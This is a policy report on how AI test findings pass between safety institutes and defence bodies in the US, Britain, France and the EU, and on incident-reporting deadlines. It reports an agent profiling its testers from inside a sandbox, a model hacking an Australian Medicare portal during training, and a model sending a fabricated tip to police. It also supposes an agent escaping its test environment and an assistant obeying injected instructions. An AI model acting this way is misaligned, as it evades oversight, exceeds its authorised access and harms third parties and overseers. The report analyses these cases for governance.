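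If the developer goes ahead against the NSA's advice, the director has no power under the order to hold the release. Officials can try to persuade the company to wait, or press for a smaller group of partners, since the framework has them collaborate on the choice. They can also ask Commerce to consider export controls, though the department's own testers at CAISI may not know of the finding, because section 3 does not require the NSA to inform them. The situation is less serious if the public release is still weeks away, but the order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and everyone else's.

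An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. In this example, access would have opened on 1 December 2026, and a finding made 20 days later would have left 70 days to deal with it. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter period probably a good change for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. Few companies would volunteer for such a delay. Sacks argued that developers could fit 30 days around their other preparations without delaying a release.

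Bearman noted, however, that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. He wanted longer access and a framework that set clear expectations about what a company does with a finding before it passes the model on. In the water-plant case, the second request would probably help more, because five working days are hardly enough to negotiate a plan, though they are enough to carry out one that both sides agreed in January.

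### What officials have put in place

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret.

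The next day officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two people familiar with the meeting who said some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others told Mitchell it would change as the technology developed. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. He argued that the agencies carrying out the order, including NIST, could not invoke executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain deliberations confidential.

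The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know. One open question was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a good deal to UK AISI.

Officials told the developers on 4 August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mitchell's sources said officials might add them later. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The exemption makes some sense because the programme counts back 30 days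 from a model's earlier release to partners, and a developer that publishes its model to everyone at once may have no such release. But nobody can recall an open-weight model or repair every copy of it, so findings before release matter more for such a model than for one that stays on the developer's servers.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference later in August, "We want access to all the models". The order offers early access only to covered models. Kosiba may have meant more ordinary access, as a paying customer or by running a copy on the agency's own network. He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

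The clearest public sign since then that companies bring findings to the NSA came on 2 December, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies assessed the matter with the companies and concluded that it posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not identify the affected systems. NIST, which publishes the government's encryption standards, was not among the issuing agencies, though it may have taken part in the assessment. The article also does not mention the voluntary framework, so the companies may have disclosed the discoveries through informal contacts instead.

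### The national-security memorandum of June 2026

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which governs how defence and intelligence agencies use AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

The memorandum gives agencies more reason to deal with developers directly. Defense One reported that agencies must form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and buy from a range of suppliers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, noted that the instruction to build these partnerships also covers the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

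The part most relevant to testing requires the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA director must do this through the agency's AI Security Center (since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center). The work with industry could include information sharing, technical support and joint testing. An NSA team could therefore test a model with its developer, and both could act on the result, without CAISI hearing of it. This is quicker than going through a civilian institute, but one part of the government may repeat another's work or miss a defect that the other has already found.

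The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to a long list of officials, including the secretaries of state and the treasury and the director of the federal personnel office, but to no one from the Commerce Department. CAISI keeps its agreements and its taskforce, but the president's main instructions to the defence agencies on AI were not addressed to Commerce, the department responsible for CAISI.

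The June 2026 memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but each agency must find its own evidence. According to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an agency head must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy. A developer with military contracts would want to know whether repeatedly declining to hand over unreleased models could count as such a pattern.

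### The dispute over NSA leadership

The NSA has secure facilities, cleared staff and knowledge of which hacking methods foreign services already use. CAISI mostly has to rely on others for these. The NSA also defends military networks, so it can use what it learns immediately.

Keeping the test itself secret is also easy to defend. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could infer from them which attacks worry the NSA most. Even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the unpublished framework, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, because developers need to know who may receive a finding before they decide whether to take part, and an attacker gains little from reading those rules.

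The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same body sets and applies the standard. If the NSA's benchmark overrates a certain kind of model, nobody outside the agencies involved is in a position to notice. Developers can't easily challenge the result either. Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, wrote that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and that a company may decline the programme but not the label. The order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's judgement.

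Koopman's point needs qualifying, because the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. A company that doesn't take part will probably avoid the label until its model is on sale, when the period for early access has passed. Being unable to contest a result matters more for companies that do take part, because they accept the label, the scrutiny and the government's role in choosing their first customers. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. It also warned that collecting these details in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

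In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics supported the order's voluntary approach but feared that the review could still become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. A large developer can afford engineers with security clearances and a secure room, but a start-up may have neither and would then learn less about its own model from the same test.

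The NSA also has a stake in the capability it measures. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the models find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This experience surely makes its testers better, but it also gives some of their colleagues a reason to want the developer to leave a useful skill in the model. That is a stronger reason for giving CAISI a place in the designation than any general preference for civilian control, because CAISI could at least ask why a finding had not gone back to the developer.

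### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that an independent assessor evaluate models before cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision, do so. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and none depends on money from the developers whose models it would assess.

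These centres are less independent of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, which is supposed to help it give objective advice. The federation recommends its candidates partly because they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. Such a centre could well catch a technical error, but it might be slower to tell its sponsor that the sponsor had kept a finding for the wrong reasons. The Energy Department's laboratories, or a centre that a civilian agency sponsors, might be better placed to do that.

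The federation admits that using an assessor takes extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That is a good answer to concerns about money, but it is less convincing about time. Suppose the assessor in the water-plant case took seven days to confirm the NSA's result before anyone told the developer. The developer would learn of the finding on Friday 26 February, and the partners would get the model on Monday.

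An assessor could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and reviewing a sample of the director's past decisions each year, since neither job would use any of the 30 days. If the NSA finds something during the access period, it could tell the developer immediately while the assessor checks the result, at the risk of an occasional false alarm. Bearman wanted outside evaluators because he doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number and speed of new models, and an assessor that only repeats their work would not reduce their workload.

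## How Britain, France and other countries connect institute and defence

An institute's place in government largely determines how its findings reach a defence ministry. Britain leaves most testing of unreleased models to its civilian institute, and defence scientists take part as partners. In France, the body that coordinates defence policy helps lead the national institute. The European Union's regulator works under a law that excludes defence.

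### The British institute's place in government

In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved UK AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Its website still names the former department as its host. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's use of AI moved with the institute, and the prime minister's own office gained an AI Taskforce.

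The institute's move to the Cabinet Office puts it in the same department as the National Security Secretariat, whose officials prepare the meetings where ministers decide defence and intelligence questions. Worrying results now pass through fewer departments before reaching those ministers. The move does not in itself give the Ministry of Defence a right to see the institute's results, so the ministry still depends on working partnerships.

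### What the institute exchanges with British defence bodies

UK AISI's clearest defence link is with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's scientists worked closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Dual-use science is knowledge that serves medicine or industry but can also help someone make a weapon. Dstl's staff at Porton Down have studied chemical and biological weapons for decades and can judge whether a model's instructions would work. UK AISI contributes the models and the skill in testing them.

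The Ministry of Defence also helps decide what the measurements mean. According to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and define the thresholds for harm. The science department did not set thresholds in fields that other departments were responsible for. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory step in six of ten attempts with a model's help and in two of ten without it. UK AISI can report those numbers, but the four departments have to decide whether they are alarming. One of the four has hosted the institute since July, which should make that discussion easier.

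The AI Security Institute also draws on the expertise of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In return, it offers measurements of how well models attack and defend computer systems. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint article on how defenders can use AI, for example to harden systems and detect threats.

The two bodies have also worked together on live government software. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a pilot that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran with them, in which teams used advanced models to search the government's public code for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the teams found more than 400, which officials then patched. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*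 (2026) reports over 1,000 vulnerabilities across two pilots. Knowledge of what models can do therefore reached people who could use it, though they were defending civilian systems rather than military ones.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings the institute together with GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, universities and companies. It started with £8.22 million of government money, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. LASR mostly exchanges research. Its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes work by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, with academics in Britain and close allied countries. Such collaboration is a good way to spread a new testing method, but a developer is unlikely to want details of its unreleased model shared that widely.

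Some critics object to the defence links themselves. When the government announced the Dstl partnership, the AI Now Institute interpreted it as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities threatened national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). Kyle's letter describes a narrower activity, assessing what models can do. But a defence ministry could use findings about how well a model helps with weapons science in its own programmes, and the letter sets no limit on such use.

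### What UK AISI published in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a good deal about cyber capabilities. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, showed continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model also did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

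About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers repeated the finding to company directors in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They wrote that the model was more capable at cyber offence than any the institute had previously assessed and that, in the institute's assessment, frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. That is an eightfold increase in a year, up from a little under threefold. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but a military planner would want to know about a change of that size.

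The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January 2027 could be free for adversaries to download between May and August.

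The institute's staff also tested what an agent could learn about its testers. They put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research. Such discoveries would be more harmful to defence testers, especially if the agent could send messages out.

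The public learns much less about the work on chemistry and biology. The AI Security Institute's research agenda expressly omits the details of its dual-use science work, the subject on which the institute cooperates most closely with Dstl. The government is also reluctant to identify the models under test. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had supplied models before release, Narayan (2026), in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary".

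The institute's most prominent publication of the year began as private advice to the prime minister, Burnham. In a letter on 29 November, the institute told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it appeared the next day. The letter gives a general judgement rather than a test result that a programme office could use, but it shows how directly the institute can now reach the prime minister.

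### France's institute under the defence secretariat

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), the institute exists to ensure national security in AI and to foster public trust, and it brings together four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national computing research institute
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms
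- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems

Indiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) leads INESIA alongside the Directorate General for Enterprise, part of the economy ministry. The SGDSN works for the prime minister, coordinates defence and security policy between ministries, and prepares the council at which the president decides the most serious questions. ANSSI is attached to the SGDSN, so if its engineers find that a model can break into a power company's network, the result is already inside the security administration.

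The armed forces ministry isn't among INESIA's four members, and it has its own AI agency, AMIAD, which builds and tests military systems. A robustness defect found by LNE's engineers would have to go through the SGDSN, or through someone's personal contacts, to reach AMIAD. The accounts of INESIA's founding cover who leads it and who its members are, but leadership by a coordinating body doesn't oblige the members to hand over a particular result.

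Some of the necessary contacts exist. According to a defence committee record of the Assemblée nationale, Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, named the SGDSN and ANSSI among the bodies contributing to work on the country's strategic review under the armed forces minister. Officials who know INESIA's work can therefore raise it in military planning. But a foreign developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an institute under a defence secretariat. In public, the French government has stressed INESIA's other purpose, which its *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes as creating trust.

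Information from the armed forces may be harder to get in return. In June 2026, Armed Forces Minister Catherine Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The phrase closely resembles the wording of Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security.

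### The European Union's exclusion of defence

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that doesn't comply. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

The Act largely excludes defence. Article 2(3) preserves the member states' responsibility for national security and excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not the customer, so the Act still covers an assistant sold to both hospitals and an army, but not a targeting system made only for the army. Under recital 24, the Act applies to a military system if someone later uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

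The AI Office may therefore learn of a defect in a general-purpose model that several armies use. Article 78 governs what it can pass on. Officials and outside experts must keep confidential what they obtain in their work, especially trade secrets and source code, and must also protect national security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers under the Act, which don't include helping a defence ministry choose a supplier.

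However, Article 78 still allows the Commission, member states and their authorities to exchange information and circulate warnings. On the most natural reading, the AI Office could warn a national authority about a dangerous defect, and that authority could alert its defence ministry under national law. Sending a full evaluation for use in a purchasing decision would be much harder to justify. The route is also indirect, because the EU has no defence ministry and each of the 27 member states would decide how to handle the warning.

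Findings could also easily fail to pass from defence agencies to civilian bodies. If a French unit discovers that a purely military assistant follows false instructions hidden in a document, the Act doesn't require the unit to tell the AI Office, even though civilian products built on the same model may have the same defect. Article 346 would give France a further reason not to report it.

Article 78 allows confidential exchanges with regulators outside the EU if a suitable confidentiality arrangement exists. It is doubtful whether an institute without regulatory powers, such as UK AISI, counts as a regulator for that purpose.

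### Joint testing between allies

The British and American institutes have sometimes tested models together, which avoids the problem of passing on results. According to the AI Security Institute, they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. In a joint test, each team can see how the other got its result, which is more useful than a summary.

Microsoft made separate agreements with the two institutes in May 2026 and announced them together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It planned shared datasets and workflows with the American scientists, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Similar agreements make it easier to compare results, but they don't necessarily allow one institute to send the other a confidential report, though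 Microsoft could send its own information to both.

A wider group of institutes cooperates mainly on methods. The AI Security Institute reported that the international network it helped found had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Methods are easier to share than findings because they need not reveal anything about a particular company's model.

All such cooperation depends on access to the models, and Britain's access became uncertain in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells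 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously kept the institute out of pre-release testing. A minister told peers in a June debate that UK AISI had been able to use both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the House of Lords record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in advance.

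Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked testers outside the United States, but the other reports support only a request. In October, after weeks of talks with Washington and the developers, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

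British defence has a stake in this access because Dstl's scientists can't help the institute assess a model it doesn't have. Defence Minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that most advanced AI came from outside Britain and that its concentration in a few countries could create strategic risks, the UK Defence Journal reported. A few weeks of American review may do little harm if British testers still get the model before its release. If they get it afterwards, attackers may be using it before Dstl or the NCSC sees any test results.

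### Originator control and national-only markings

Even when both countries have tested a model, one may be unable to read the other's conclusions. Under originator control, whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. Intelligence services depend on this rule because they would share far less if recipients could pass on their reports freely.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 normally lets an agency pass classified information it has received to another agency whose staff have the right clearance and a need to know. The agency that produced the information can require its own approval first by marking the document, typically "ORCON" ("originator controlled"). A separate marking, "NOFORN", bars release to foreign nationals. Officials can also apply NOFORN to controlled unclassified information, so they can withhold even unclassified results from allies. Britain has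 a comparable marking, "UK EYES ONLY".

Suppose British and American testers attack the same unreleased model, the British team writes a prompt that defeats its safeguards, and both teams keep the logs. An NSA analyst then recognises the prompt from intelligence about a foreign hacking group, adds a paragraph about the group to the American report, and marks the whole document NOFORN to protect the source. The British testers still have their prompt but don't know that the group is already using it. GCHQ might learn this through its own exchange with the NSA, which dates from a 1946 agreement, but it would then have to tell the institute.

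The analyst could avoid most of the problem by putting the intelligence in a separate annex, so that the rest of the report could carry a marking that permits release to Britain. It would help even more if the institutes agreed before the test who owns the logs, who may read the joint conclusions and which defence bodies may receive them. They would also need the developer's agreement, since a confidentiality contract can give a company much the same control as an originating agency has.

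The rule isn't absolute. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had warned that publication would damage intelligence sharing, but an American court had already made the substance public. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order disclosure of sensitive information in such cases. An official would therefore be wise to ask an ally before sending its test result to another department.

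| Jurisdiction | Host or lead body | Main route to defence | Publication practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Work with Dstl, the NCSC and LASR | Publishes many cyber results; withholds details of dual-use science |
| France | SGDSN and Directorate General for Enterprise | Through the SGDSN and ANSSI; the armed forces ministry is not a member | Depends on the member body |
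| European Union | European Commission's AI Office | Warnings through national authorities | Article 78 protects confidential information |
| United States, for comparison | NIST, in the Commerce Department | TRAINS Taskforce; the NSA leads separate classified tests | Fewer public reports from CAISI in 2026 |

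## Who must be told when testing finds a threat, and how soon

A notification duty requires someone to report a finding to a particular recipient by a particular time, whereas originator control and confidentiality agreements limit who may share it. Governments have written many notification duties for hacked computer systems but few for dangerous AI models, and most of them bind companies rather than public bodies.

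### The parts of a notification duty

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is a good example because it covers nearly every part that a notification duty needs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, and it is still only a proposal. Section 5 would add a clause to the Defense Department's contracts with suppliers of frontier models, requiring the suppliers to report "covered incidents".

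Gillibrand's list of events that would trigger the duty to report includes foreign espionage, tampering with training data and the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It also includes material vulnerabilities and "materially concerning" behaviour, such as deception, a marked increase in hacking skill or help with biological weapons. A contractor might therefore have to report a test result even if nothing went wrong during the test. The duty would cover every model the contractor develops, including those the department has not bought.

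The reporting period can start when the event happens, when the company notices it, or when the company realises it is serious. The bill allows 72 hours from discovery for theft, espionage and tampering. It allows seven days for vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour, counted from when the contractor discovers something that the department's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The reasonable-person test is sensible because without it a company could delay the deadline by taking a long time to decide whether a finding is material.

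Reports would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The defense secretary would then have to send them to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the NSA's AI Security Center, Cyber Command and two other senior officials. CAISI is not on the list, though the secretary may add other agencies. The defense secretary would have seven days to notify the congressional armed services committees, but the bill sets no deadline for telling the contracting officer, who may be about to renew the contract.

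The company must report what happened, which model was affected, what harm the incident could do to the department's work, and whether it has told any other agency. It must also give the dates of the incident and its discovery, so officials can see how long the company took to notice. It only has to include what it knows at the time, because few investigations finish in three days.

The weakest part is the protection for companies that report. The department would have to safeguard trade secrets, and a company would not lose its legal privilege by reporting. But nothing in section 5 stops a contracting officer from holding an honest report against the company when it next bids. The contractor would also have to send updates as it learns more, but the department would not have to reply, judge whether the repair is adequate or warn anyone else who uses the model.

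### What developers must tell governments

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule since then appears to require a developer to report that its model is dangerous.

The nearest replacement is a set of ten voluntary practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The last three concern reporting. Suppose an agent in training leaves its test environment, takes over a university's server and uses it to break into a bank. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the developer should notify both the bank and the university, even though the university was not the final target. It should also give their technical staff a timeline and transcripts of what the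 agent did.

The developer should then make any legally required reports, for example to CISA. The agencies ask it to follow these by voluntarily sharing information with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The voluntary report should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, because an ordinary cyber report might describe only the damage to the bank's system. Finally, the developer should publish details where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to the news site The Vanguard USA. The practices don't appear to set a number of days for any of the voluntary steps.

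They cover only "control incidents", the agencies' term for cases in which an agent acts without instruction, and near misses, which stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent when a tester asks has not caused a control incident.

The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an adversary caused it by hiding commands in material the model reads. That excludes the hypothetical Army assistant that obeys a false entry in a maintenance log. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an intruder, but it makes the practices a poor way to report robustness defects.

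National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits and insurance contracts. It also notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations. That is prudent for a company, but it may make the reports slower and less candid.

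Under the Defense Department's contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012, contractors must report within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident that affects covered defence information, the systems that hold it or certain critical services. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the department can examine them. The clause covers compromised networks and the information on them, so a test showing that a model can plan an attack on a power station would not trigger it. Theft of a model's weights might not trigger it either, if the thief took them from a commercial server that held no defence information. The department also omits the clause from contracts solely for off-the-shelf products.

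The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets the same limit for civilian infrastructure. Once a final rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

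The Act is still a useful model for AI because it covers both how reports are shared and how they are protected. CISA must make reports available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not base enforcement actions on them.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, depending on the harm. The article does not name defence ministries as recipients.

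### The Senate proposal and the defence bill

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced a second bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026. It would apply to companies that have or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Such a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

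The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Contractors would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and protect their models from theft, and report material security incidents. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days, so an executive who hid a theft would have to sign a false statement within 90 days.

Accounts of the deadlines differ. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as stolen weights. For vulnerabilities and worrying model conduct, they would have seven days from discovering that the problem is material. The Vanguard USA, which cited the bill's text, applied the 72 hours to any information or development presenting an acute national security risk, and mentioned seven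 days only as the secretary's deadline for informing Congress. If a company's own tests found a dangerous capability that posed an acute risk, the company would have three days to tell the Pentagon on The Vanguard USA's account, but might have a week on Vincent's.

Both bills depend on the contract, so a developer with no Pentagon business would not have to report anything to the department, however capable its model was at hacking. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the House, would instead apply to models that the Commerce Department designates as capable enough to pose significant risks. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would report to Commerce within seven days of discovering dangerous activity, and Commerce would tell congressional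 leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill would permit sharing with intelligence agencies "where appropriate", so Commerce, which houses CAISI, would decide whether defence agencies heard about a finding.

If Congress passed Moran's bill and either Senate bill, a large developer might have to report the same theft to two departments by different deadlines. That would be a nuisance for the company, but neither department would depend on the other to learn of the theft.

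S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and was still a separate bill in October. Its best chance of becoming law may be as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed eight days earlier on a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senator Tim Kaine later said he expected the authorisation and defence spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported.

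The House has considered a much less demanding version of the idea. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the secretary issue guidance on insider threats but would not require contractors to follow it or report anything. Negotiators who wanted to satisfy reluctant companies could keep the guidance in S. 5601 and drop the deadlines.

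The Defense Department could write a reporting deadline into its next agreement with a developer without waiting for Congress, though the developer would have to accept it. Participants in a NIST workshop in May saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### When the clock starts: the Australian Medicare case

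On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model hacked a Medicare portal during training. The portal was run by Services Australia, the Australian government agency that pays health and welfare benefits. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Only the month of discovery is given, so OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report it.

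The 72-hour limit in the Senate bills is a useful comparison, although no American rule with that limit covered this incident. The date in the last row of the table is invented.

| Start of the clock | Three-day deadline | Notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains access, 18 June | 21 June | 81 days late |
| OpenAI becomes aware, if on 1 August | 4 August | 37 days late |
| OpenAI becomes aware, if on 31 August | 3 September | 7 days late |
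| OpenAI decides that the incident is material, say on 8 September | 11 September | 1 day early |

The same conduct is therefore almost three months late or slightly early, depending on an easily missed phrase in the bill that sets when the clock starts. Starting it at the event is unfair, because nobody can report what they don't know. Starting it when the company decides an incident is material makes it too easy for the company to extend the deadline by delaying that decision. Starting it at discovery is best, provided the rule defines discovery as the moment an employee has good reason to suspect an incident, even if the legal department hasn't yet agreed.

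Starting the deadline at discovery still has a serious weakness, because a company that monitors its agents badly will discover little. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Anthropic could not have broken a 72-hour rule in that time, because the deadline would not have started. A notification duty therefore needs a separate duty to monitor, or it will favour developers who don't look for incidents.

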